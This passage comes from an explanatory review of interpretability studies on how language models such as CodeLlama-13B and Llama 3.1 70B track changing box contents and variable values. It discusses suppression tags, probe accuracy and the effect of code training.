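The predictions held in all three cases for CodeLlama-13B and in two for Llama 3.1 70B. The case with two pills is the fairest test. In the first case, a human reader might also assume that the writer had the wrong box number and meant to remove the hat.

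Erasing the tag repaired most errors in the first two cases, which is strong evidence that the tag causes them. It repaired far fewer of CodeLlama-13B's errors when the object returned. Tang and colleagues point out that the model then also needs to know which operation came last, which the tag doesn't encode. Llama 3.1 70B almost always got this case right, so it must have some way to let a later addition override an earlier removal.

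The repair shows that correction is possible, but it isn't a general fix, because Tang and colleagues chose the best layer for each case and intervened only where they already knew the model had gone wrong.

The main experiments used no worked examples, which matters most for the largest model. Llama 3.1 70B answered 28.8% of single-operation questions correctly in this format, compared with 91.3% when given two examples. With examples, most models tested still suppressed objects removed from other boxes. In CodeLlama-13B, however, the suppression no longer depended on how close the two boxes were in the description, so the examples may change part of the mechanism.

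### Old contents are easier to read than new ones

Ravulapalli and Chadha also trained probes on the boxes task, as a small part of their study of checkpoints. Probe accuracy was 0.54 to 0.87 for a box's initial contents but only 0.00 to 0.29 for its updated contents. This fits a model that stores what each sentence states and doesn't replace it when a later sentence changes the facts.

This result is weak evidence by itself. The preprint names no models for it and describes the test in one sentence. Ravulapalli and Chadha label it "declaration-confounded" because the prompt states the initial contents, so a probe may only be detecting those words. They don't conclude that the models lack the updated state.

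Their results on Python programs suggest the opposite. Six models had to follow a variable's value through a program. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe still found the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as a random guess among the values present. The probe wasn't just picking the most recent value. The right value was often the model's second choice, so the model's own scores also contained the information, and the probe never did better than those scores.

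The evidence from real Python programs was less clear. Probes on four code models identified a variable's final value much more often than random guessing from the whole vocabulary would, but no more often than picking at random from the values present in the program. So the models may represent some computed values in code, but the experiments don't show how widely they do so.

### What code training seems to have taught

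In Kim and colleagues' comparison, further training on code more than doubled Llama 2 13B's accuracy on boxes whose contents had changed. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B retrieves added objects and uses a suppression tag tied to an object's name. They did not find intermediate states, which should have appeared if training on code had improved accuracy by teaching the model to run through the operations like a program.

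One wouldn't expect a model to learn the tag from code, either. If a program removes "cup" from one list, a "cup" in another list stays. CodeLlama-13B must have been trained on many programs like that, yet it left out the second pill more than half the time.

Code training probably didn't create the suppression. An appendix to Tang and colleagues' paper repeats the comparison of object scores in other models, including Llama 2 13B, the base model of CodeLlama-13B. Removing an object from one box also lowered its rank in answers about another box in Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, but not in Llama 2 7B, which almost never answers correctly after a single operation. Tang and colleagues describe these three as models without code pretraining, although Llama 2's general training data included some code.

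This is the paper's only comparison of the two models. Tang and colleagues didn't train the probes on Llama 2 13B or give it the three kinds of story on which CodeLlama-13B makes mistakes. Code training most likely made existing retrieval and suppression work more reliably on changed boxes, but it could also have added new heads. Giving both models the story with two pills, once in English and once as Python lists, would show whether code training taught box-specific removal that works only in code.
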